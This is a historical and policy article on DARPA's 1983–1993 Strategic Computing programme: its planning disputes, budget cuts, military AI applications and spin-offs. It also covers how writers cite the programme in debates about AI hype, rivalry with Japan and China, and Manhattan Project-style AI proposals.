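# DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as a comparison in debates about AI policy and AI timelines

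## What Strategic Computing promised and how it ended

Strategic Computing was an American military research programme that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build machine intelligence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, ran it, at first as the Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme funded faster chips, computers with many processors working at once, and artificial intelligence (AI) software. DARPA's planners expected these to combine into machines that could see, follow speech and reason, but the programme produced no such machine. Different writers on AI policy and AI forecasting now cite it as evidence that AI programmes oversell and then collapse, that ambitious public research pays off late and indirectly, or that no programme succeeds before its technology is ready.

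Any account of those ten years relies on one book, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which draws on DARPA's documents and dozens of interviews. DARPA commissioned the history but then withdrew its support, and Roland finished the book without the agency's money. The agency never flatly refused the two historians a file, but it never gave them full access, and some of their best documents came from the garages and attics of former staff. When they asked a group of the programme's veterans to name one document from it that a reader could take at face value, nobody could think of one. The book's dates and budget figures are probably its most reliable part, since much of its account of who wanted what depends on the memories of people with reputations at stake.

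The programme's total of $1,000,417,775.68 comes from accounting sheets that the Defense Department released under the Freedom of Information Act, and the sheets don't make clear whether the sums were committed or actually spent. Secret funds also moved in and out of the programme's budget, in roughly equal amounts according to one former official. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury 2020), a shorter account, follows the book so closely that it provides little independent confirmation.

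### DARPA, expert systems and the Fifth Generation

President Eisenhower created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. In 1981 it had only 147 staff, about half of them programme managers, to distribute a budget of $576.2 million among universities, companies and government laboratories. DARPA usually aimed to develop a risky idea far enough to show that it worked, then hand it to industry or the armed services. Most attempts failed, and Roland and Shiman cite estimates of the failure rate as high as 85 percent.

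DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office had funded the ARPANET, from which the internet grew, and much of the early American work on AI. In the mid-1970s a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, cut AI projects whose researchers could not show a practical use. Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped to build the ARPANET, took over the office in 1979 and began trying to restore the funding.

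By then AI researchers had had some success with expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. Programmers interview the specialists about how they reach their conclusions and store the facts and rules in a knowledge base. Another part of the program, the inference engine, applies them to each new case. DENDRAL, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1960s, identified molecules from laboratory readings. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that an expert system for configuring its machines was saving it $40 million a year.

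However, each new subject required new interviews. DARPA therefore wanted "generic" systems, AI software that users could apply to many tasks without rebuilding it. A generic expert system would come with the reasoning software built in, and users would only have to add the facts and rules of their own field.

The final impetus for Strategic Computing came from Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced in October 1981 a ten-year project to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The earlier generations were stages of hardware, from vacuum tubes to chips that held a whole processor. The announcement alarmed Congress more than it did DARPA, but DARPA officials used it to argue for a programme of their own.

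### The pyramid

The plan that DARPA published in October 1983 shows Strategic Computing as a pyramid. The bottom layer is shared infrastructure, such as networks and research machines, and chips are above it. The next layer is computer design, chiefly parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. Conventional machines of the time ran every step in turn on one processor, and designers could see a limit to their speed. Above that is AI software of four kinds: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Three military applications come next, and the planners labelled the peak "a broad base of machine intelligence technology".

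What distinguished the programme from ordinary research funding was the claim that all these layers could advance together. Better chips would make the parallel computers possible, the computers would finally give AI the power it lacked, and the AI would run the military machines. Each application was also supposed to force progress in a particular kind of software:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the army, was a driverless scout that would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look over a target and report back. It was to drive the work on vision.
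- The Pilot's Associate, for the air force, would help a fighter pilot with everything from monitoring the aircraft's systems to tactics, and was to drive the work on speech.
- The battle management system, for the navy, would estimate what enemy forces were doing, propose strikes and simulate the results. It was to drive the work on natural language, so that officers could question it in ordinary English.

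All three needed expert systems far beyond any that existed. The planners estimated that the land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at a rate of 7,000 a second, and that naval battle management would need 20,000 rules. Expert systems of the day held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, compared with 30 to 40 million on contemporary machines, and the whole computer had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet.

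### Push, pull and the rewriting of the plan

Kahn and Robert Cooper, who became director of DARPA in July 1981, shaped this plan but disagreed about what it was for. Kahn believed in what economists call technology push, which means funding a broad technical base and letting uses emerge from it. He liked to compare research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they would find. Cooper preferred technology pull, which means setting a specific application and then funding whatever it needs. He had run a NASA space centre and was used to projects with a fixed goal and a schedule, and he wanted to know what the money would buy and by when.

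The drafts show Cooper's view gaining influence. In his first proposal, of September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and expected only one or two military applications to get properly under way in that time. In his second, of May 1983, he made real concessions by extending the programme to ten years, naming three applications and setting some dated targets for computer speed. But he left the applications mostly to a second phase, and gave them only $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase.

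Cooper still thought he could not sell it to Congress. He had privately sounded out members and their aides, who told him that a request for hundreds of millions of dollars needed a clear payoff. Roland and Shiman describe this as strong advice, but Salisbury writes that Congress made the funding depend on concrete objectives and milestones.

When Kahn went into hospital for an operation in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. Conway, a chip design specialist, had just joined Kahn's office from Xerox. She took a small team to a contractor's offices outside Washington and produced a shorter, livelier text built around the military applications. Kahn found it "inflammatory" when he returned. He agreed to supply the dated milestones Cooper wanted, with help from researchers around the country, on condition that the document carried no author's name.

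The plan dated 28 October 1983 reversed the reasoning in the May draft. Military applications determined what the AI software had to do, the software determined the design of the computers, and the computers determined the chips. A land vehicle replaced an underwater one, which gave each of the three services an application. Charts at the back scheduled every part of the programme year by year to 1993. Congress approved the money, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December.

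The rewrite secured the programme's funding but created a practical problem. The companies building the applications started work at the same time as the researchers who were supposed to supply the technology, so they had to begin with what already existed. The schedule also depended on breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn's view looks more realistic in hindsight, since the applications that did well were those for which the underlying software happened to be ready. They also doubt that Kahn would have had a programme at all without Cooper's promises.

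### Cuts, a shelved plan and a new name

By the end of 1985 DARPA had spent more than $100 million on Strategic Computing and had 92 projects running at 60 institutions. Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left. The new head of the computing office, Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, supported the programme but doubted one of its central ideas, the generic system. Software tended to fail outside the setting it was designed for. A vision system for steering a vehicle, for instance, would probably be no use on an assembly line. "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving," Amarel later said. He moved the AI work towards systems for particular tasks and gave lower priority to the companies developing general-purpose expert-system tools.

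Late in 1985, soon after Amarel arrived, Congress cut military research spending, which cost DARPA $47.5 million. In December Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Defense Department had to absorb half of the $11.7 billion reduction for 1986. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the department lost more. DARPA's technical offices lost a total of $121 million. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing for 1986. After the cuts, and after Congress reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University, $104 million remained.

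The figures only partly support some insiders' claim that these cuts caused the programme's failure to achieve more. Parallel computing was cut most, its 1986 budget falling from nearly $40 million to under $25 million, yet it became the programme's most visible success. The AI budget fell much less, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and recovered to $22.9 million the following year. The cuts did hurt AI indirectly, because several applications never received the parallel machines their builders had been counting on. But Amarel's doubts about generic systems were technical, and more money would not obviously have resolved them.

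Decisions inside DARPA hurt AI much more. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who succeeded Amarel in late 1987, thought the field lacked the basic ideas it needed and that spending could not supply them. He compared pursuing AI to trying to row to the moon. Under Schwartz, the computing office's budget for AI and robotics, inside and outside Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle in April 1988. Schwartz put what he could into parallel computing, which was advancing.

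In 1989 Steven Squires, who had run the parallel-computing work, wrote a plan, which DARPA never released, for a second phase from 1990 to 1995. It kept the pyramid but removed "machine intelligence" as a separate layer and placed it under "software". Researchers had hoped that enough computing power would let AI programs grow from small, controlled problems to large ones, but it had not, and the new label reflected this. The plan also added computer networking and, as the Cold War was ending, dropped much of the military tone of 1983.

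DARPA stopped talking about Strategic Computing. It published no annual report on the programme after 1988. Salisbury says the agency also stopped mentioning it in congressional testimony that year, while Roland and Shiman describe a more gradual fading. In March 1990 DARPA's director, Craig Fields, did not mention the programme by name at the annual budget hearings.

By then several federal agencies had been preparing a joint programme in high-performance computing, which would replace Strategic Computing. Squires and his colleagues had helped to design it. Its goals were faster machines and better networks, and its showcase problems, the "grand challenges", were large scientific calculations. Congress first gave DARPA money for the programme in the autumn of 1990 and passed the High Performance Computing Act the following year. Squires's projects moved to the new programme, but Strategic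 Computing remained a budget category until 30 June 1993.

Salisbury calls this ending a "collapse", a word that fits the AI goals better than the programme. Nobody announced a cancellation, and the yearly budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. DARPA gave up on a reusable expert system, general-purpose machine vision and machine intelligence as a stated aim, and Congress never asked it to explain why. Much of the computing research continued under the new name. Some of the AI work also did well. Roland and Shiman judge that the speech and natural-language projects met or exceeded the 1983 targets, the navy got two working planning systems, and a later logistics program called DART was used in the 1991 Gulf War.

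Only part of the $1 billion went to AI. In 1986, the AI research budget was about a fifth of the programme's available funds. The true share was higher because the military applications also included AI work, but much of the money paid for chips, parallel computers and the equipment researchers needed to use them.

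## Strategic Computing as a warning about hype, foreign threats and military funding

Critics were calling Strategic Computing a mistake within months of its launch. In March 1984, Newman told an online AI discussion group that Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, had just cited the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy under Reagan (*Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, 1984). Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale University, gave a better-known warning later that year at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where he introduced a panel on whether people expected too much of AI.

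### McDermott's worst case

McDermott asked the audience to suppose that within five years Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation project would also fail, companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the backlash. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. *The Dark Ages of AI*, the transcript published by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), shows that he thought even a milder version was unlikely.

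*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, concludes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". Details in the column and in Roland and Shiman suggest that what happened was more uneven.

| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles fail to roll | The land vehicle did roll, but DARPA cancelled it in April 1988. The programme's budget peaked that year, while its AI goals faded without an announcement. |
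| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project helped Japan's computing infrastructure but did not take the country past the United States. |
| Every start-up fails | IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two expert-system companies that DARPA had supported, retreated to their earlier niches. Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers, stopped making hardware. |
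| Large companies lose interest | The expert-system industry collapsed, though the US Department of Commerce still put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. |
| Nobody can get money for AI | DARPA's computing office cut its AI and robotics budget by about a third between 1987 and 1989. |
| Researchers rename their projects | Work on neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI systems, went on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". |

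Another panellist, Ron Ohlander, who managed AI projects at DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought there would be enough successes to maintain government funding, and probably to increase it. Fellow panellist John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed an expert system that saved Digital Equipment money, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology. He expected them to learn what it could and couldn't do. This proved too hopeful. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, Digital Equipment needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

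B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to identifying the technical problem. He complained that people were looking at a few working systems and assuming that "all it takes is more of the same". Strategic Computing's planners were making that assumption about expert systems, because they expected several systems working together to run 30,000 rules once the computers were fast enough.

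### Promises that won the money

Salisbury argues that the programme "over-promised and under-delivered", and that the Pentagon should not do the same with future AI projects. She grants that speech recognition and natural language did well, and that science makes no progress by aiming low, but she thinks these successes look small beside the money spent and the original goal. She adds that some observers doubted the schedule at the time, because one delay near the bottom of the pyramid could hold up everything above it.

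Two of the doubters sat on a panel that the Pentagon had asked to study military uses of the new computers. Robert Everett had played a key part in building the American air-defence computer network, and Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360. Neither believed that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He wanted the government to back powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving, and Roland and Shiman credit him with foreseeing a development that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led. The panel did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, and it put the two men's objections deep inside a generally favourable report.

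It is less clear what an honest planner should have done. Roland and Shiman think that the claims made for any big government science project grow with its price, and they compare Strategic Computing with the space shuttle and with nuclear power, which was promised to be "too cheap to meter". They tell a story in which President Kennedy wanted a bold technological project in his first year in office, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested removing the salt from seawater. Kennedy told Wiesner that he was a great scientist but a lousy politician, and decided to send astronauts to the Moon instead.

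Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, finds similar pressures across military technology. Programme managers misrepresent their projects to win resources, the armed services compete with one another, and the American military has a "can-do" culture that favours technological solutions. One exaggerated promise can also lead to another. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that AI researchers of the 1960s promised DARPA too much, fell short, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal.

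If so, urging officials to resist temptation, as Salisbury does, probably won't change much, because an official who resists may get no programme. Kahn's modest early drafts of the Strategic Computing plan are an example. Roland and Shiman make the more practical suggestion that Congress should require a technical and managerial review of any project on this scale. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed in 1993 that DARPA had switched from machine intelligence to high-performance computing, but by then the change was complete.

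*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) describes two booms in American AI before the mid-1990s, each ending in a bust. The Communications of the ACM column argues that the first bust never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. If the column is right, the bust of the late 1980s is the only clear one in the period, and one case is weak evidence for a regular cycle of hype and collapse.

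### Japan then, China now

Garvey is more original on foreign threats. He argues that by the 1970s, AI researchers had broken so many promises that DARPA no longer believed them. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, found that he could raise money just as well by warning that Japan might develop the technology first as by promising what AI might do.

The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project had consulted Feigenbaum, and at its launch conference in Tokyo in 1981 he gave an invited speech that praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of wealth and that Japan, which had few raw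 materials, was therefore trying to dominate the knowledge industry and with it the world economy. They wanted a large American project in response. Garvey replies that the Japanese project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that Japan would do to American computing what it had done to the car industry. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista advised him to spend substantially more. According to Roland and Shiman, the Japanese threat did more than any other argument to sell the programme in Congress, although Kahn and Cooper had the least faith in it.

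Britain followed with the Alvey programme, worth about $500 million, and the European Community with ESPRIT, which had $1.5 billion for its first five years. Garvey describes the result as an arms race in which one programme's budget helped to justify the next. He also presents Strategic Computing and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies, as responses to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. The dates don't fit this well, because Kahn wrote his first proposal in September 1982 and the companies formed their consortium in January 1983. The book did not start Strategic Computing, though Feigenbaum's campaign helped to sell it.

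The threat faded when Japan's economy collapsed in the early 1990s. American computer scientists then called the Fifth Generation a failure, and many claimed they had never taken it seriously. Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programmes as strictly. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme a success already, because "We've got the money." Roland and Shiman, who are kinder to the programme, note that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during its ten years, though they share the credit among many companies and projects. They also report that even some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong path from the start.

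In 2018 Garvey saw the same thing beginning again, with China in Japan's place. But he conceded that this threat "may have some substance behind it", since the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with heavy spending on research and close ties between civilian and military work. This weakens the parallel considerably, because Feigenbaum had misdescribed what Japan was doing, whereas the threat from China would be real if China is in fact trying to lead in AI.

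The comparison still supports a narrower lesson, that a rival's ambitions are not evidence that a particular programme will work. Fear of Japan brought DARPA money but did not make machine vision any easier.

### The military as customer

Severo Ornstein belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 as an electronic discussion among researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California who were worried about nuclear war. In 1984 he and his co-authors wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the programme combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman also published an assessment of the plan in *Computers and People* (1985).

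The group had moral objections as well as technical ones. It believed the military applications drove the rest of the programme, so even chip designers would be contributing to weapons that killed without human control. A driverless scout could easily become a robot tank, and the group asked who would write the tank's rules for opening fire and how it would recognise a child in its path. Ornstein and the AI researcher Terry Winograd also thought computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. Many people suspected that Strategic Computing was secretly part of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which had a similar name and began the same year.

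Roland and Shiman found no evidence for this suspicion. Cooper thought missile defence would not work in his lifetime and helped to move it out of DARPA. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, reviewing their book in *ARPA and SCI*, calls the connection "quite tenuous", but that remark seems to be mainly about missile defence, and Gwern accepts that Strategic Computing kept its military links throughout. The early spending is better evidence that those links were loose. In 1984 the three military applications received only 14.7 percent of the programme's money, while microelectronics and shared infrastructure received more than half, although the planners expected the applications' share to grow.

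In the land vehicle project, a military application did set the pace. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, was building the vehicle while universities and other companies developed the vision software. DARPA signed the contracts in the wrong order, so Martin Marietta started work before most of the vision researchers had any money. MIT did not get its contract until August 1985, after the vehicle's first public demonstration. DARPA had added that demonstration to the schedule at six months' notice, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings.

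That first test, in May 1985, was modest. The vehicle had to follow about a kilometre of fairly straight paved road, and it could drive without its vision system for up to a quarter of the way. Its software found the edges of the road in a camera image and steered midway between them. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, with the vision system in control for 870 metres. Six months later it had to travel at 10 kilometres an hour, take a sharp bend, stop at a junction and turn round, using vision the whole way.

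It passed that test too, but its vision was unreliable from one day to the next. The software could distinguish the road from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. Tree shadows and repaired patches of road also caused trouble, as did the low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles in the tarmac.

No single method worked everywhere. The first sometimes showed the road folding back underneath itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate, and useless on hills. A third method handled hills but not bends, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the computers available.

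The next demonstration was always a few months away, so the engineers chose whatever would pass it. One contractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the contractor couldn't test it in a car park. Martin Marietta had agreed to let university researchers test their own ideas on the vehicle, but it was usually too busy preparing for the next run. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that the programme was losing its scientific goals to "engineering and demos". In a successful demonstration in November 1987, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic dustbins. A review panel met at the test site the next day, and one member, Takeo Kanade, also of Carnegie Mellon, called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the dated milestones soon afterwards and cancelled the vehicle the following spring.

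Roland and Shiman find Kahn's view more realistic than Cooper's, partly because of the vehicle's history. They think the vehicle "stifled" vision research instead of pulling it forward, and used up money that might have done more good elsewhere.

This is hard to blame on the army's needs. The army had little interest in the vehicle, and one officer complained that anything so big, slow and white would make an easy target. The pressure on Martin Marietta came mostly from DARPA's wish to impress Congress and the press, and a civilian agency could easily have done the same. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA needed *more* involvement from the armed services, because the navy had worked closely on its battle management system, the most successful of the original applications.

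Carnegie Mellon's work is also a rough test of how much the demonstrations mattered. The university built its own research vehicle, the Navlab, partly to escape Martin Marietta's schedule, and its researchers could take risks that the company could not. Yet in 1991 they still reported that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road. With fewer demonstrations, the programme would probably have produced better research, but still not the vehicle that DARPA had promised.

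### A Manhattan Project for AI?

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted "a kind of space shuttle program" for AI, whereas more recent proposals tend to invoke the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they need.

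The Manhattan Project had a defined product. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and had good reason, based on physics, to think a bomb was possible, and everyone would know whether it had worked. The project still needed new inventions, such as another way to set off the plutonium bomb after the designers found in 1944 that their planned version would not work. But the goal stayed the same, and the project's leaders could move money and people to whatever was holding it up.

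Strategic Computing had no such test for "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", so DARPA could change the goal without admitting failure. Roland and Shiman draw a similar contrast with the Apollo Moon landings. They argue that a central plan can work when all the parts of a system are "in hand or within reach", but that Strategic Computing depended on parts nobody had yet invented.

By that standard, Strategic Computing looks like the closer precedent for what the commission proposed. The programme and the proposal both involve a foreign rival, military priority, many private contractors, and a goal whose achievement is much harder to recognise than an explosion. The case for the bomb comparison depends on how much invention is still needed. If developers can reach general intelligence mainly by adding computing power and data to methods that already work, money can buy progress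 much as it did in the 1940s.

Officials have generally preferred to cite successful programmes as precedents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares competition in AI to the space race, and the president's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme for using AI in science, invokes the Manhattan Project. Neither document mentions Strategic Computing, nor does the commission's recommendation. Salisbury, Garvey, Gwern and the *Communications of the ACM* column all discuss Strategic Computing, but did so before the commission made its proposal. Using their arguments against a Manhattan Project for AI therefore extends them to a plan they did not address.

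## Strategic Computing as a case for ambitious public programmes

Some computer scientists see Strategic Computing as an early investment that took decades to produce results. Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that represents computing researchers. They want their field to set itself "grand challenges" on the scale of the Moon landings, and cite Strategic Computing as one of its few past attempts. In their view, the programme "outlined the framework" for the advances of the following decades.

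Regli and colleagues argue that the goals of 1983 "came to fruition" under later programmes. DARPA's Grand Challenges, a series of public competitions, advanced driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2007 and emergency robots between 2012 and 2015. Apple's voice assistant Siri came out of CALO, a DARPA programme of the early 2000s to build an office assistant that could learn. Companies then took over both fields. They think computing usually develops through "gradual progress followed by explosion". Researchers build separate tools for years until somebody can combine them into something nobody had planned, as happened with the internet and with large language models. If that is right, 1993 was too early to judge the programme.

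DARPA's later success in reaching a goal does not show that Strategic Computing helped. Regli and colleagues cover the programme in a few sentences and don't trace money, people or methods from it to the later successes. Assessing each claimed benefit requires knowing whether the work had begun before the programme, what the programme paid for, and who else might have done the work.

### What the programme paid for

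MOSIS, a service that made experimental computer chips, was already running when Strategic Computing began. Manufacturing a single chip was expensive, so MOSIS combined designs from many students and researchers into one batch. According to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, they could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. The service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. MOSIS made early graphics processors and chips for several of the parallel computers that Strategic Computing funded.

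Kahn had funded MOSIS before 1983, so Strategic Computing deserves credit only for sustaining it. Roland and Shiman say nobody could turn MOSIS into a business and DARPA kept paying for it as a public good. Without public money, university researchers would probably have made far fewer chips. But MOSIS was a shared service with no grand goal, so it is better evidence for funding research infrastructure than for planning a breakthrough.

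Speech recognition research also predated Strategic Computing. DARPA cut most of its speech contracts in the mid-1970s, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the contractor BBN carried on, according to the Good Science Project, an organisation concerned with how science is funded and run. Much of their progress came from hidden Markov models, which calculate the sequence of words most likely to have produced a recorded sound. Strategic Computing restored the funding, supporting eight contractors and paying Carnegie Mellon to combine their results. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy, and DARPA never had to lower its target of about 10,000 words.

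Gwern counts these among the first speech recognisers of any practical use, though deep learning has since replaced their methods. The programme almost certainly sped up the work. But the researchers had kept going for years with little help from DARPA, and MIT's speech group later found commercial partners to replace the programme's money, so the work would probably have continued without it. The connection to Siri is much weaker, because CALO began about a decade after Strategic Computing ended, so Siri is a better argument for DARPA's persistence than for this programme.

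Parallel computing is the achievement that can best be credited to Strategic Computing. Earlier designs had failed because their builders could not find a practical way to connect many processors to each other and to memory. DARPA supported several competing designs, including Thinking Machines' Connection Machine and Intel's Touchstone series. By 1993 these two companies had about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers. The machines worked, but they were very hard to program and suited only some kinds of problem. That year the General Accounting Office criticised DARPA for "overemphasizing hardware" while the software was still primitive. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and some observers thought DARPA's support had protected it from the market for too long.

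Gwern considers DARPA's investment in the Connection Machine a big success, even though today's computers look nothing like it, because it proved that thousands of weak processors could work together and that such machines would sell. Conventional machines were nearing their speed limit, so the industry would presumably have turned to parallel designs eventually, but DARPA's money probably made that happen sooner.

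### From the Navlab to driverless cars

Strategic Computing started the Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's research vehicle. Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI projects, suspected that Martin Marietta would be too busy with its demonstrations to try new vision methods on the army's land vehicle. He later said he also had "a hankering to just see what a university could do" with much less money. DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two Navlabs, while the first phase of the land vehicle cost more than $13 million.

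The most important result was not called for in the 1983 plan. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, trained a small neural network called ALVINN on about 1,200 simulated images of roads. Other systems steered by using hand-written methods to find the edges of the road, but ALVINN learned from examples which way to steer. In 1988 it drove about as well as the university's existing software. His colleague Chuck Thorpe recalled that by 1990 Pomerleau was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later Navlab, using a newer system of Pomerleau's, travelled from Washington to San Diego and drove itself for 98 percent of the way. It had trouble, among other places, on fresh asphalt in Kansas at night, where no lines had been painted.

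The cross-country drive came two years after Strategic Computing ended, and the Grand Challenges came nine years after that. Gwern calls the vehicles of the 1980s "direct ancestors" of the competitions and thinks Waymo, Google's driverless-car project, would not exist without them. But Gwern says only that it "seems possible" that the vehicles encouraged DARPA to hold the competitions. Carnegie Mellon was already testing its vision software on a smaller robot, the Terregator, before DARPA paid for the Navlab. The research would probably have continued in some form, though with less room on board for computers and the students who fixed them.

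### The claim that DART repaid everything

The largest financial claim is based on DART, a logistics program that the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), by Richard Fikes and Tom Garvey (a different Garvey from the critic of the Fifth Generation scare), DART used expert-system routines connected to databases to check whether transport plans written by people were feasible. This cut the time needed from four days to hours. Fikes and Garvey call DART the first major operational use of AI by the military.

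The claim that DART paid for earlier research comes in several sizes:

- Roland and Shiman report a belief that DART's contribution to the war justified everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing.
- Gwern takes them to mean that it saved more than the whole programme had cost.
- Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director during the war, said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months.
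- Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a US Department of Commerce report of 1994 for the claim that it repaid 30 years of AI research spending by the entire US government.

None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings, and Reis had an obvious interest in his claim being accepted. Gwern points out that even if Reis was right, his claim might mainly show how expensive wars are, how inefficient military logistics had been, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

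It is also unclear how far DART belongs to Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman treat it as an application that the programme added later. Fikes and Garvey say it came from a separate planning initiative that DARPA and an air force laboratory created after Strategic Computing. Tate dates that initiative to 1989–1998 and puts its budget at about $66 million, so it overlapped with Strategic Computing, which remained a budget category until 1993. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) was prepared for the same DARPA office that had run Strategic Computing. The programme had paid for military planning software and for the people who could write it, so it probably helped DART. But DARPA had been funding research on automated planning since 1966, and DART could have grown out of that work too.

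### Whether the spin-offs justify the cost

Salisbury accepts many of these successes but still considers the programme a failure. She writes that being able to "salvage some treasures from the wreckage" does not mean the ship hasn't sunk. This is a good reply to anyone who simply lists spin-offs, because a billion dollars given to almost any large group of capable computer scientists would have produced something useful. A defender has to show that this programme did better than another use of the same money would have.

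Roland and Shiman come closest to arguing that Strategic Computing supports the case for ambitious public programmes. They judge that it "probably spent its funding as effectively as any government research program", and more effectively than most. But they don't compare it with other programmes in any detail, and they say that a proper technical and managerial appraisal was beyond their study. DARPA itself has not used the argument. Roland and Shiman observe that its directors never mentioned Strategic Computing when listing the agency's successes for Congress.

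Roland and Shiman also call the programme "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base", which fits its returns well. MOSIS, the speech research and the Navlab all did well even though the layers of the pyramid did not advance together as planned. Their results support Kahn's case for spending generously on a broad range of computing research, but offer little support for organising that research around one very ambitious goal.

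### Customers for research

The Good Science Project, writing for people who run agencies modelled on DARPA, draws more practical lessons from the three military applications. It treats the navy, air force and army as three customers for the same kind of research.

The navy project was the best of Strategic Computing's military applications. DARPA's contractors set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, close to the operations centre, and fed it the same live data that the staff were using. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first expert system arrived in June 1986, and by 1987 the software could do some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours. Because the system was already running on real data at headquarters, the navy did not have to rely on laboratory results.

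Secrecy made this harder for a related system that the navy was testing aboard a ship. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers working on it had no security clearance, so they developed their software on invented data that they hoped looked realistic. Twice a year they handed over a new version and waited to hear how it had performed. To compensate, the navy sent staff to the university for long stays.

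The air force was almost as keen, but the Pilot's Associate never went into service. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each offered to pay half the development costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised a pilot on evasive action in a simulator, although it needed three hours to process 30 minutes of flight. Other problems were harder than speed: the system's separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. The air force's managers wrote in 1991 that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They did not consider this a failure, because one purpose of the project had been to find out what technology was missing.

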